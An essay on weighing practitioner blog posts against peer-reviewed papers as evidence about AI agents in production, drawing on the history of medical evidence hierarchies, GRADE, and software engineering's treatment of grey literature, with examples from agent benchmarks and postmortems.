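# Practitioner reports and peer-reviewed papers as evidence about how AI agents behave in production

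## What is being weighed, and what weight means

Evidence about how AI agents behave in everyday use comes from papers by researchers and from reports by the people who build or run agents. These reports include engineering posts, talks, and postmortems (accounts of a failure and its causes). Many readers follow the rule "peer-reviewed beats blog" and rank the papers higher by default.

Even a small practical question, such as whether an instruction file helps a coding agent do its work, can lead a reader to both a research paper and a practitioner report. A programmer can put such a file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in the project's folder, and the agent's software adds the text to what the model reads. According to *Agent READMEs* (2025), these files record a project's architecture, test commands and coding conventions, so that nobody has to explain them again in every session.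 The research paper, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), tested coding agents with and without an instruction file. The practitioner report, *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, is an engineering post by Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, and compares an instruction file with other ways of supplying documentation. The reader has to decide how far each should change their opinion, and what to do if the two seem to disagree.

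### Agents, and agents in production

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model requests an action, such as running a command or searching the web. The software around the model (the harness) carries out the request and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) settled on much the same wording in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Usage still varies. Willison also noted a looser definition in OpenAI's press material, "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user", which mentions neither tools nor a loop. Two writers can therefore give different figures for "agents" without contradicting each other.

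An agent is in production when it does real work for real users, rather than running in a test or demonstration. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), who interviewed and surveyed people with such systems for *Measuring Agents in Production*, also count pilots as deployed. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with settled wording, known right answers and a fixed scoring method, whereas users in production leave things out, change their minds and correct the agent halfway. Production data are often confidential, so the best record of what the agent did stays inside the company. Mistakes have real consequences, and operators can find out about them late. Operators of an insurance agent told Pan and colleagues that they learned of errors through financial losses or delays to patients' approvals.

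The system itself also keeps changing. In April 2026 Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, after users complained that its coding agent, Claude Code, had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short. Each change reached a different share of users at a different time, and Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problem at first. Someone who tested Claude Code in February and again in early April, with the same model and the default settings, would have tested two different agents under the same name.

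### Who writes about them

Academic researchers tend to test agents on public tasks and describe their methods at length, but they seldom have access to records from working deployments. Developers (here, the companies that train the models) can see how large numbers of customers use an agent, but they also sell it. Deployers run agents on another company's models. They know their own users, costs and failures well but may know little about anyone else's. Vercel writes from a similar position, since coding agents have to work with its framework. Outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, test models they neither train nor sell.

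These groups overlap. The instruction-file paper, for example, has three authors at ETH Zurich, a university, and two at LogicStar.ai, a company.

A practitioner report is an account by people who build or run agents. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) defines peer review as the critical assessment of a manuscript by experts who are usually not on the journal's staff (*Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*). A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before such review, or without it. Preprints look like peer-reviewed papers, which is one reason the ICMJE advises authors to choose archives that clearly mark preprints as not peer-reviewed (summarised by the EQUATOR Network, a health-research reporting body, in 2022). Gloaguen and colleagues released their study of instruction files as a preprint in February 2026, so the rule "peer-reviewed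 beats blog" does not favour it over Vercel's post.

### Design, venue and author

The rule runs together three separate properties of a source.

A study's design is how its data were produced. In a controlled experiment, the investigator changes one thing, holds the rest constant and compares the outcomes. An anecdote describes what happened to one person or team, with nothing to compare it to. The venue is where the work was published, which determines whether outside experts read it beforehand. The author's position is what they were able to see, and the author's interests are what they stand to gain if readers believe the result.

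Good designs and reviewed venues often go together, which is why the rule works as well as it does, but controlled comparisons also appear on company blogs. Vercel published one in which it put four set-ups through the same tests: no documentation, documentation that the agent could open on demand, the same documentation with an explicit order to open it, and an index placed in the instruction file. Wix, which offers tools for building websites, compared ordinary documentation with condensed guides in *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals*, also on a company blog. Reviewed journals, meanwhile, publish some work that has no such controls. Medical journals, for example, have long printed case reports, in which a doctor describes a single patient.

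The remaining combinations are familiar. Domenic, a programmer who took part in a METR trial of AI coding tools, wrote a personal essay about the experience. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports a large experiment, and the site of the machine-learning conference ICLR lists it.

| | On a blog | In a journal or at a reviewed conference |
|---|---|---|
| **Controlled experiment** | Vercel's four set-ups; Wix's 250 evaluations | Bjarnason and colleagues on chance variation in agents' scores |
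| **Anecdote** | Domenic's account of taking part in a trial | A doctor's report on a single patient |

For a claim about cause and effect, Vercel's comparison probably deserves more weight than the case report, even though ranking by venue alone would put the case report first. Venue still matters, because a competent reviewer would have asked how many tests Vercel's pass rates were based on, and Vercel gave only percentages. A sound design also doesn't remove Vercel's interest in the result. Vercel makes the framework in question, and its post ends with a command that installs the file it recommends.

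### Weight as a likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio provides a common measure for comparing sources that differ in all these respects. It is the probability that a given report would appear if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would appear if the claim were false. A ratio of 1 means that the report is not evidence either way. The further the ratio is above 1, the more the report supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

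The ratio acts on odds, in the sense of the chance that a claim is true set against the chance that it is false:

*odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio*

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain tool makes an agent's work more accurate, which is odds of 30 to 70. A report then appears that is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by 2 gives 60 to 70, and 60 out of 130 is about 46%. The reader should now be considerably more confident in the claim but still think it slightly more likely false than true.

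To do the same calculation with counts, suppose 30 of 100 such claims are true. If a report like this appears for 60% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, then 18 true claims and 21 false ones have a report. So 18 of the 39 claims with a report are true, which is again about 46%.

The author's interests affect the bottom half of the ratio. A vendor might publish a success story in 90% of cases if the tool worked and in 80% of cases if it did not, because some customer is always satisfied. The ratio is then 90 to 80, or 1.125, and the reader's 30% rises only to about 33%. Even an accurate story carries almost no weight here, because the vendor would probably have found one like it if the tool did not work. An admission against the author's own interest is stronger evidence. A company has little reason to announce that it degraded its own product unless it did, so Anthropic's postmortem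 is fairly strong evidence that the three faults occurred, but much weaker evidence that there were only three.

A likelihood ratio depends on both the report and the claim, so the same document can be strong evidence about one claim and almost no evidence about another. A ranking of source types misses this because it gives each document a single place regardless of the claim.

The numbers in these examples are invented. In practice, readers have to estimate a source's likelihood ratio by judgement, and one careful reader may arrive at 2 and another at 4. The measure is useful because, to estimate it, readers have to ask how probable the report would be if the claim were false, a question that the label "peer-reviewed" does not answer.

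### Three ways for a report to mislead

A report can be convincing even when its claim is false. The investigator may have mistaken the cause of the result, the result may hold only where the study took place, or the investigator may never have seen the cases that would have contradicted the claim.

A study has internal validity if it shows what produced the result in the setting it examined. In studies of agents, the computer's resources can affect the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in which only the machine resources varied, across six settings, while the harness and tasks stayed the same. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with unlimited resources than under strict limits. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, the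 extra resources mostly prevented crashes, and changes in the score stayed within the range expected from chance. Beyond that, the agent could install large software packages or run heavy test suites, so it solved tasks that it could not solve before. An investigator who ran one model with ample resources and a rival under strict limits might credit the model with a lead that came from the hardware. Scores also vary by chance. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 agent runs and found that a score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run was selected.

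A result has external validity if it holds in another setting, and here the setting that matters is production. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent's change to the code counts as a solution if it passes automated tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what enters a project's code, reviewed 296 agent-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these were badly written, some broke something else, and some did not fix the problem. METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, because they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had actually adopted.

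The test scores accurately measured whether the tests passed, but treating them as a measure of usable work is a further claim. The size of the gap may well have changed, since the newest model in the study dates from autumn 2025. METR also notes that the agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, and it does not present the gap as a limit on what agents can do.

A selection effect arises when some cases are more likely than others to be observed. It can bias a randomised experiment as well as blogs, where teams write up their successes. In August 2025 METR began a trial with 57 programmers, who listed tasks from their own projects and were told at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reported that between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held some tasks back because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided "issues like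 AI can finish things in just 2 hours" because the same work by hand would take 20 hours. Other programmers declined to take part at all, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. The trial was therefore short of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. Random assignment makes the comparison fair among the tasks that people submit, but it cannot correct for the ones they withhold. METR concluded that its estimates of the time saved, 18% for programmers who had been in an earlier trial and 4% for new recruits, were probably too low, though both were uncertain enough to be compatible with no saving.

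Whether "peer-reviewed beats blog" is a good rule for judging evidence about AI agents depends on three questions. Where did ranking kinds of evidence come from, and what problem was it meant to solve? Does the ranking apply to AI agents, including when one company trains the model, runs the agent and publishes the research on it? And when a paper and a practitioner report agree, how much more confident should a reader be than with either alone, given that both may contain the same mistake?

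## How medicine came to rank kinds of evidence

In 1979 the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination advised doctors on what to include in a routine check-up. Some measures were supported by good studies and others by little more than habit, so the task force labelled its advice by the kind of evidence behind it. Later medical rankings of evidence developed from those labels.

| Level | Kind of evidence |
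|---|---|
| I | At least one properly randomised controlled trial |
| II-1 | Well-designed cohort or case-control studies |
| II-2 | Comparisons between times or places with and without the treatment, or dramatic results without a control group |
| III | The opinion of respected authorities, drawn from clinical experience |

In a randomised controlled trial, investigators assign patients at random to receive the treatment or not. A cohort study follows people who already take the treatment and people who do not. A case-control study starts with people who have a disease and similar people who do not, then looks back for differences in what they took or did. Cohort and case-control studies are observational, because the investigators leave the choice of treatment to patients and their doctors.

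The level of evidence also determined the strength of the recommendation. Atkins, Eccles and colleagues (2004) explain in *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations* that level I evidence led directly to a strong recommendation.

### Sackett, Guyatt and the pyramid

David Sackett, a member of the task force, worked at McMaster University in Ontario, where he and his colleagues were trying to apply the methods of epidemiology to patient care. *Hierarchies of Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Blunt, 2015) traces the list's later history there, including further rankings that Sackett published in 1981 and 1986. His colleague Gordon Guyatt coined the term "evidence-based medicine" in 1991 for a movement that wanted ordinary doctors to look up and judge studies themselves instead of deferring to senior colleagues.

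Busy doctors needed a quick way to judge evidence. The McMaster group first offered a checklist of questions: Were patients assigned to treatments at random? Were patients and doctors unaware of who was getting the drug? Did the investigators count everyone who entered, including dropouts? The checklist was little help when no trial existed, and in 1995 Guyatt and others turned to a hierarchy, so that doctors would at least know what to look for next. By 2002 they had made the hierarchy one of the movement's two "fundamental principles" in their handbook.

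Other organizations wrote their own rankings. Blunt collected about 60 for his thesis, and *Levels of evidence* (Field, 2025) puts the current number at 195. Many are now drawn as pyramids, with trials, or reviews that combine several trials, at the top. *Levels of Evidence, Quality Assessment, and Risk of Bias* (Sargeant, Brennan and O'Connor, 2022) credits Sackett with the pyramid in 1989, but Blunt treats it as a later fashion and complains that its designers never explained what the shape meant.

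### Why trials went to the top

The case for this ranking is clearest in a treatment that doctors had good reason to trust. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats very well, and doctors could see this on a heart tracing. It seemed to follow that the drugs would save lives.

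The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that inference. Its investigators first gave each patient a drug and kept only those whose extra beats it suppressed, so the drug appeared to work in every patient they compared. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue the drug or take a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The investigators had already stopped giving both drugs because of the excess deaths.

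Doctors had read the tracings correctly, and the drugs did suppress the irregular beats. But the drugs also more than doubled the death rate, which even a careful doctor could not easily have noticed. At CAST's rates, a doctor with 20 such patients would expect 1.7 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.7 without them. One additional death among people who have recently had a heart attack looks like a result of the disease.

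Confounding is one reason everyday experience is a poor guide to whether a treatment works. It mixes the effect of a treatment with the effect of something else that differs between the groups. If doctors give a new heart drug mainly to patients who are strong enough to tolerate it, those patients will live longer even if the drug is useless. Assigning patients at random prevents anyone's judgement about them from influencing who gets the drug, and in large groups the remaining differences between the groups tend to be small.

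Doctors' memories are also selective. They remember striking recoveries and grateful patients who came back, but may never hear what happened to patients who went elsewhere. A trial is less likely to lose track of those patients because it follows a list drawn up at the start.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose a patient averages 100 extra heartbeats an hour but has anything from 50 to 200 on a given day. A doctor who starts treatment on a day with 200 will probably see a lower number next time even if the drug does nothing, and may wrongly credit the drug. A control group exposes the error because its numbers fall too. A team that rewrites an AI agent's instructions after an unusually bad week can be misled in the same way.

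### Were doctors and researchers separate?

The ranking puts trials at the top and expert opinion at the bottom, but the people who drew it up were not only researchers. According to Blunt, many of the early leaders of evidence-based medicine, including Sackett and Guyatt, both treated patients and did research. Trials like CAST also depend on practising doctors to recruit and treat the patients. The same cardiologist could contribute to level I evidence and hold a level III opinion, so the ranking does not place researchers above practitioners.

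Blunt describes epidemiologists who resented the suggestion that their research needed a doctor's training to be useful, and doctors who resented having their experience ranked below studies of populations. Guyatt later concluded that most doctors would never learn to appraise a study. He told an interviewer in 2005 that a minority would practise evidence-based medicine in the full sense and the rest would be "evidence users", who relied on summaries by trained appraisers.

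Most hierarchies of the 1980s and early 1990s ranked only kinds of population study. They left out clinical experience, which a doctor would combine with the studies. The Canadian list, which included expert opinion, was an exception. From 1998 onwards, hierarchies commonly put expert opinion and reasoning from physiology at the bottom. On Blunt's reading, this meant that doctors should use their experience only where studies were missing. He considers this more radical than the movement's early position, although both critics and supporters usually say the movement grew more moderate.

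Medicine ranked kinds of evidence before it separated the people who judged evidence from those who applied it, so that separation cannot explain how the ranking began. Expert opinion ranks low because it is hard to see an average treatment effect from one clinic, for a professor of medicine as well as for a village doctor.

### GRADE, step by step

The Canadian list's simplicity helped it spread but was also its main weakness. Atkins and colleagues, writing for the GRADE group (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), asked whether a small, badly designed trial should count as level I, what to do when trials conflict, and whether an observational study must stay at level II however convincing it is.

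The group had twelve assessors judge six leading ranking systems against the same criteria, and their judgements agreed poorly. Most of the assessors had helped develop one of the systems, and the group acknowledged that they may have favoured the ones they knew. They did agree that all six had important gaps, and only one, from the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, seemed to suit questions about benefit, harm, diagnosis and prognosis.

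GRADE still uses study design to set the initial rating. Reviewers first choose a question and the outcomes that matter to patients. They rate the evidence for each outcome separately, because a trial may be good evidence about survival and poor evidence about pain. The rating can be high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low (Jerkert, 2021, *On the Meaning of Medical Evidence Hierarchies*). Reviewers then look for reasons to change the rating.

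| Change | Reason | What the reviewers have found |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Risk of bias | Flaws in the studies, such as staff who could foresee the next patient's group |
| Lower | Inconsistency | Results that differ between studies with no good explanation |
| Lower | Indirectness | Patients, treatments or outcomes unlike those in the question |
| Lower | Imprecision | Too few patients or events to pin down the effect |
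| Lower | Publication bias | Signs that disappointing studies remain unpublished |
| Raise | Large effect | A difference too big for ordinary confounding to produce |
| Raise | Dose-response | Larger doses that go with larger effects |
| Raise | Opposing bias | An effect that appears although the likely distortions would have hidden it |

Each reason usually moves the rating by one level, but a very serious flaw or a very large effect can move it by two. A panel then weighs the rated evidence and the balance of benefit and harm, and makes a strong or weak recommendation. Unlike in 1979, high-quality evidence does not automatically lead to a strong recommendation.

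A trial can therefore end up rated below an observational study. In *Down with the Hierarchies* (2013), the philosopher Jacob Stegenga discusses RECORD, a randomised trial that GlaxoSmithKline set up to show that its drug rosiglitazone was safe for the heart. The main outcome combined hospital stays and deaths from any cardiovascular cause, including many that the drug could not have affected, which made a real difference harder to detect. The participants had heart attacks at about 40% of the rate of comparable people outside the trial. A reviewer might lower RECORD's rating from high to moderate or low for indirectness and perhaps bias. The early evidence that smoking causes lung cancer came from observational studies and would start at low, but smokers developed the disease so much more often than non-smokers that a reviewer could raise the rating two levels, to high.

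### Designs, not places of publication

Neither the Canadian levels nor GRADE's starting levels use journal publication or peer review as a criterion. An unpublished randomised trial still counts as a randomised trial, and an expert's opinion stays at level III even when a famous journal publishes it. Only one of GRADE's reasons for changing a rating concerns publication. Reviewers lower the rating when they suspect that the published studies are more favourable than the full set of studies.

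Case reports most clearly show the difference between ranking study designs and ranking publication venues. *Extending an evidence hierarchy to include topics other than treatment* (Merlin, Weston and Tooher, 2009) describes the four-level ranking that Australia adopted in 1999, which puts case series and case reports at the bottom. Yet some journals publish only case reports, as Field notes. People who cite medicine to argue that peer-reviewed papers outrank blog posts are treating a ranking of designs as a ranking of venues.

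### Thalidomide and the value of a low-ranked report

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. In 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, separately linked it to severe malformations in newborns. In a short letter to *The Lancet*, McBride wrote that almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug had multiple severe abnormalities, compared with a usual rate of about 1.5% for congenital abnormalities, and asked whether other readers had seen the same. The letter described no trial or planned comparison. By the time it appeared in December 1961, the manufacturer had withdrawn the drug in West Germany after Lenz's warning. Common estimates are that 10,000 or more children were affected.

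Governments then set up systems to collect such warnings. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964, let doctors report a suspected reaction without proving its cause, and in 1968 the World Health Organization (WHO) began pooling reports from ten countries. The disaster also strengthened the case for trials, and in 1962 the United States Congress required manufacturers to show through "adequate and well-controlled" studies that a new drug worked. The two reforms were compatible because a claim of benefit requires different evidence from a report of a rare harm.

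The likelihood ratio shows why. Suppose a birth defect affects 1 baby in 10,000, but 1 in 5 if the mother took a certain drug (these figures are invented). A doctor has ten patients who took the drug, and two of their babies have the defect. That outcome is about 670,000 times as probable if the drug causes the defect as if it does not.

The ratio for a published letter is much smaller, because only doctors who see something odd write one. If 100,000 doctors each have ten patients on the drug, the chance that at least one doctor sees two or more cases by coincidence is about 4%. If the drug is the cause, at least one doctor will almost certainly see that many. The letter's ratio is therefore a little over 20, which is still considerable.

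Now suppose a doctor writes that a drug cures an illness from which 60% of patients recover anyway. If each of the same 100,000 doctors gave ten patients a drug that did nothing, about 600 would see all ten recover. Enthusiastic letters would arrive whether or not the drug worked, so their ratio is close to 1.

If only 1 in 100 suspicions of this kind is correct to begin with, a ratio of 20 means the letter raises the probability to less than 20%, which justifies an urgent search for more cases but not a firm conclusion. Some suspicions turn out to be wrong. The manufacturer of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, withdrew it in 1983 amid lawsuits over birth defects. Later studies found no increase in defects, and American regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

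Trials have trouble detecting rare harms, partly because they enroll too few people. If a drug injures 1 patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 750 people, about as many as in CAST, has a 93% chance of having no cases. Trials also tend to leave out frail or pregnant people. Stegenga points out that most serious harms are discovered only after a drug is on sale, mainly through observational analyses of doctors' reports.

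CAST, however, found a harm, and a randomised trial was the right way to find it. Jerkert argues that the important distinction is whether investigators specified the outcome in advance. CAST's investigators had planned to count deaths, so the trial could detect an increase as readily as a decrease. Nobody had planned to count malformed limbs in the babies of patients taking a sedative. For the same reason, a programmer's account of an agent doing something no benchmark tests for can be valuable even though it describes a single case.

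### Should there be a ranking at all?

Stegenga wants to abolish hierarchies, starting from the point that readers always use a particular study rather than a kind of study. An ideal trial would remove the differences between groups that could explain a result, but real trials fall short. He cites an assessment of 127 trials in which only 15% reported how investigators randomised patients, and another of 107 trials in which 85% left it unclear whether staff could foresee the next patient's assignment. Sargeant and colleagues make the related point that a trial with a subjective outcome, such as a patient's impression of pain, may be more open to error than a cohort study with an objective one, yet a ranking by design alone puts the trial first.

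How much Stegenga's bad trials damage the ranking depends on what the ranking means, and Jerkert distinguishes four meanings. The strictest is that any trial is stronger evidence than any observational study, which bad trials plainly refute. The second is that a trial is stronger than an otherwise equal observational study, but real trials and observational studies differ in so many ways that such pairs are hard to find. The third is that trials are *typically* stronger, and the fourth is that the best feasible trial is stronger than the best feasible observational study. Bad trials do not refute either of these last two, which Jerkert considers the most credible. He thinks that "typically stronger" fits GRADE best.

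The strict reading appears in the movement's own textbook. Blunt quotes a later edition, which told doctors to check the abstract to see whether a study was randomised, and said "if it isn't we can bin it". The first edition had accepted non-randomised evidence when an effect was very large. Jerkert allows that the strict rule might suit a doctor with a few minutes to decide, but not a panel with months.

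Stegenga doubts that GRADE's flexibility saves the idea of a hierarchy. He argues that reviewers who consider several features of a study have given up the hierarchy and might as well use a full scoring checklist, some of which have more than twenty questions. He replies similarly to the philosopher Jeremy Howick, who defends hierarchies for most cases but would weigh together all evidence of sufficiently high quality, including evidence about how a treatment works in the body. Stegenga thinks this concedes the point and leaves open what "sufficiently high quality" means and how to weigh the evidence. Whether GRADE is still a hierarchy seems largely a question of wording. Stegenga's more practical complaint is that a rating which starts from a study's design can move only a step or two for each other merit or flaw, however important.

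He also objects that one ranking cannot serve every question. A trial may show that a treatment works somewhere, but a doctor needs to know whether it will work for their own patients, whom the trial may have excluded. Merlin and colleagues had found that people were applying the Australian levels, which were meant for treatments, to questions about diagnosis and prognosis, and were using the level in place of a proper assessment of the study's quality. The revised Australian levels have separate rankings for five kinds of question.

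Blunt shares the aims of evidence-based medicine but would drop hierarchies from it. He argues that they encourage readers to appraise each study in isolation, when how strongly it supports a conclusion may depend on what other evidence exists. GRADE avoids part of this problem because its reviewers rate a whole body of studies, but he objects that it directs attention to average effects. A hypothetical sleeping pill might give half its users two more hours of sleep and the other half one hour less, for an average gain of 30 minutes. A doctor with excellent evidence for that average still would not know which patients should take the pill. Blunt accepts that a hierarchy might still be justified as a rule of thumb if using it improved patients' care, but he finds the evidence for that weak.

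Jerkert largely sides with the critics on combining evidence. Knowing that trials are typically stronger is not enough to work out how to combine one flawed trial with three decent observational studies. Jerkert quotes a narrower rule from Howick and Alexander Mebius, that trials should be preferred when well-conducted trials and well-conducted observational studies conflict. This rule is sensible for judging a treatment's average effect on an outcome chosen in advance. A reader who knows only a study's design can reasonably treat trials as stronger by default. A reader who also knows the study's size, its flaws and the question it is being used to answer can estimate the likelihood ratio directly, and should use that estimate instead.

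People nevertheless still use the simple lists, despite much of this argument. The WHO adopted GRADE, but Blunt cites a study that found it in only 37% of the organisation's guidelines. In a later essay, *Are hierarchies history?*, he used Google search data to show that interest in hierarchies had held steady while searches for evidence-based medicine declined. He also found that people who looked up hierarchies mostly went on to the older lists and pyramids, not to GRADE. Search traffic is a rough measure of what people use, but these findings fit the way the idea has spread. Speech therapists in the United States adopted a traditional ranking, and software engineering also borrowed from medicine's scheme.

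## How software engineering came to rank papers above blogs

Kitchenham, Dybå and Jørgensen (2004), in *Evidence-based Software Engineering*, complained that people chose methods for building software by "fashion and hype rather than scientific evidence". They proposed that the field copy evidence-based medicine, and reworded five steps from Sackett's textbook for doctors. A team turns its problem into a question that studies can answer, looks for the best evidence, and appraises it for validity, size of effect and usefulness. It then combines the result with its own expertise and its customers' circumstances, and afterwards reviews how well the process went. The scheme included practical experience, but mainly the team's own, and its advice on finding evidence was about searching for research articles.

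Like the medical rankings, the proposal graded evidence by how investigators produced it. Kitchenham and colleagues borrowed Australian guidelines for judging a study by its design, precautions against bias, statistical precision, effect size and relevance to practice, but not by where it was published.

They also saw where the comparison with medicine fails. In the best drug trials, neither the patient nor the doctor knows who is taking the drug, but programmers know which design method they are using, so their enthusiasm may affect the result. The effect of one method on a finished product is also hard to isolate because so much other work comes in between. And although doctors report unexpected side effects of drugs, software companies have little incentive to tell competitors about bad experiences with a new tool.

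A year later, the same three researchers brought publication venue into the argument in *Evidence-Based Software Engineering for Practitioners* (Dybå, Kitchenham and Jørgensen, 2005), an article for working programmers. They wrote that outside referees make a manuscript "more trustworthy", and that readers need "additional insight" to evaluate research that has appeared only on the internet. They kept the claim modest, warning that published research is sometimes poor. Their checklist for appraising a study begins with who paid for it and whether the researchers have an interest in the result, and does not include where the study appeared.

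Peer-reviewed evidence was also scarce. A search of nearly two million article abstracts, run as an example of how to search, looked for studies of professionals doing pair programming, in which two programmers share one computer. It returned four papers, none of them about professionals. Many programmers had presumably tried pair programming by then, but the databases did not include what they had learned.

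### How practitioners' writing dropped out

The main tool software engineering took from medicine was the systematic review. Reviewers set a question, search for every relevant study by a stated method, apply fixed rules about what to include, and combine the results. Those rules determined whether a review included grey literature, which is writing issued outside journals, conferences and commercial publishers, such as blogs, white papers and technical reports.

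In the field's standard guidelines, Kitchenham and Stuart Charters told reviewers to look at grey literature, but they used the word "grey" only twice and gave little help with it. Most reviewers left it out. *Grey Literature in Software Engineering* (Kamei, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) examined 446 reviews published in prominent venues, mostly between 2011 and 2018. Only 126 used or searched for grey literature, and 95, about a fifth of the 446, used it to answer a research question. An earlier study found grey literature in 76% of reviews, but it used a broader definition that included theses and conference proceedings.

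Kamei and colleagues report that reviewers often exclude unreviewed work because they consider it less reliable. It is also harder to search for in a repeatable way. Another team can repeat a search of a database that indexes papers, but search engines' ranking methods are hidden. Web pages also disappear, and 49% of the links to grey literature in these reviews no longer worked.

Some of the apparent difference in quality came from the scoring. Kitchenham and others gave grey sources lower marks than peer-reviewed ones in an early review that included both. But as Kamei, Wiese and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Use of Grey Literature*, the scoring gave extra credit for peer review, so the marks are not independent evidence that reviewed work is better.

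### Reviews with more than one voice

Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä argued in *The need for multivocal literature reviews in software engineering* (2016) that reviews limited to formal publications may give no insight into what practitioners do. They recommended the multivocal literature review, a systematic review that also searches for blogs, videos, white papers and similar material. Education researchers had named the method in the early 1990s. A 2026 review used it to study systems in which several AI coding agents work together.

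The same three authors set out the procedure in *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews* (2017). Reviewers first decide whether to include grey literature. They search for it separately, usually with an ordinary search engine, and need a rule for when to stop. Some teams read the first 50 results. A team studying DevOps, the practice of combining software development with day-to-day operation, read 230, after which most results were job advertisements. Reviewers then assess each source's quality, extract its claims and combine them with those from papers.

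The method can change what a review finds. Of the 234 sources in the DevOps review, 201 were grey. The guidelines' authors reviewed the literature on when to automate software tests. Two-thirds of their 78 sources were grey, and they believe they would have missed much of what test engineers knew without those sources.

Garousi and colleagues' advice on when to use the method is less helpful. It consists of seven questions, such as whether the formal literature lacks evidence and whether context matters to the subject, and a single "yes" counts in favour of including grey literature. They admit that the answer to the context question would almost always be yes in software engineering. They also say that not every review should include grey literature, but their checklist is little help in identifying the exceptions because it nearly always favours inclusion.

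### Three tiers of grey literature

Once reviewers included grey literature, they needed a way to sort it. Garousi and colleagues adapted a scheme from management research that has two dimensions. The first is how well a reader can establish the producer's expertise. The second is outlet control, the extent to which somebody produces, moderates or edits the content by explicit and transparent criteria. Both vary by degree, but the scheme groups sources into three tiers.

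| Tier | Outlet control and credibility | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| First | High | Books, magazines, government reports, white papers |
| Second | Moderate | Annual reports, news articles, presentations, videos, question-and-answer sites, wiki articles |
| Third | Low | Blogs, emails, tweets |

The medical rankings sorted evidence by study design, whereas these tiers sort documents by outlet, so they can put a vendor's white paper two levels above an engineer's post that contains measurements. Vercel's comparison of four ways to give a coding agent documentation belongs in the third tier because it appeared on a blog. If Vercel had issued the same text as a white paper, it would belong in the first tier, although the data, the method and Vercel's interest in the result would be the same.

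Vendor white papers seem a particularly poor fit for the top tier. Several people may edit one, but they may be checking that it supports sales. As with a success story, the vendor may be about as likely to publish a white paper whether or not its claims are true, however polished it is.

Garousi and colleagues allow a source to move to another tier because of its content. A presentation that only suggests new ideas, for example, would drop to the third tier. They also reproduce a second classification, which lists both blogs and preprints as grey literature. By that standard, the preprint by Gloaguen and colleagues on instruction files and Vercel's post are both grey literature.

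### Judging the post instead of the blog

Austen Rainer and Ashley Williams, who study practitioners' blogs, object that the quality of grey literature cannot be judged by its medium alone. Williams, Shardlow and Rainer (2021) repeat the objection in *Towards a corpus for credibility assessment in software practitioner blog articles*. They accept that readers need some filter, because there is far more grey literature than academic literature and its quality varies greatly, but they would have readers assess each article individually.

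In *Practitioner-generated blog posts as evidence for software engineering research* (2020), Rainer and Williams analysed a survey of 44 software engineering researchers and found no consensus on how credible blog posts are or on a standard set of criteria for judging them. Most answers amounted to "it depends". The two criteria that stood out as important were whether the author gives reasons for a claim and whether they support it with evidence or personal experience. Respondents also commented on authors' bias, sincerity and professional background.

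In the 2020 survey by Kamei and colleagues, 53 of 76 Brazilian researchers had used grey literature, and they tended to trust it when it came from a renowned person or institution. A well-known author may know more and have more reputation to lose, but that does not make up for a missing control group.

One admired blog shows how much results on the two main criteria can differ. Williams and colleagues had annotators label 19,996 sentences from 234 posts by Joel Spolsky, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The annotators labelled 9,202 sentences as claims, 2,590 as accounts of personal or professional experience and 1,586 as reasoning. They found only 22 that gave statistics or other data. Spolsky also wrote advertisements and jokes, and a single blog cannot represent all blogs. Still, a reader who wants to know whether a method causes an improvement would find little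 evidence in his posts, whereas Vercel's post, which is also in the third tier, at least reports a comparison.

Rainer and Williams also applied the researchers' standards to the researchers' own survey answers. Some respondents made claims without citations, examples or much reasoning, as bloggers do. People write less carefully in a survey than in a paper, but surveys of practitioners collect the same sort of answers, and researchers publish the results as evidence.

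### What programmers believed at Microsoft

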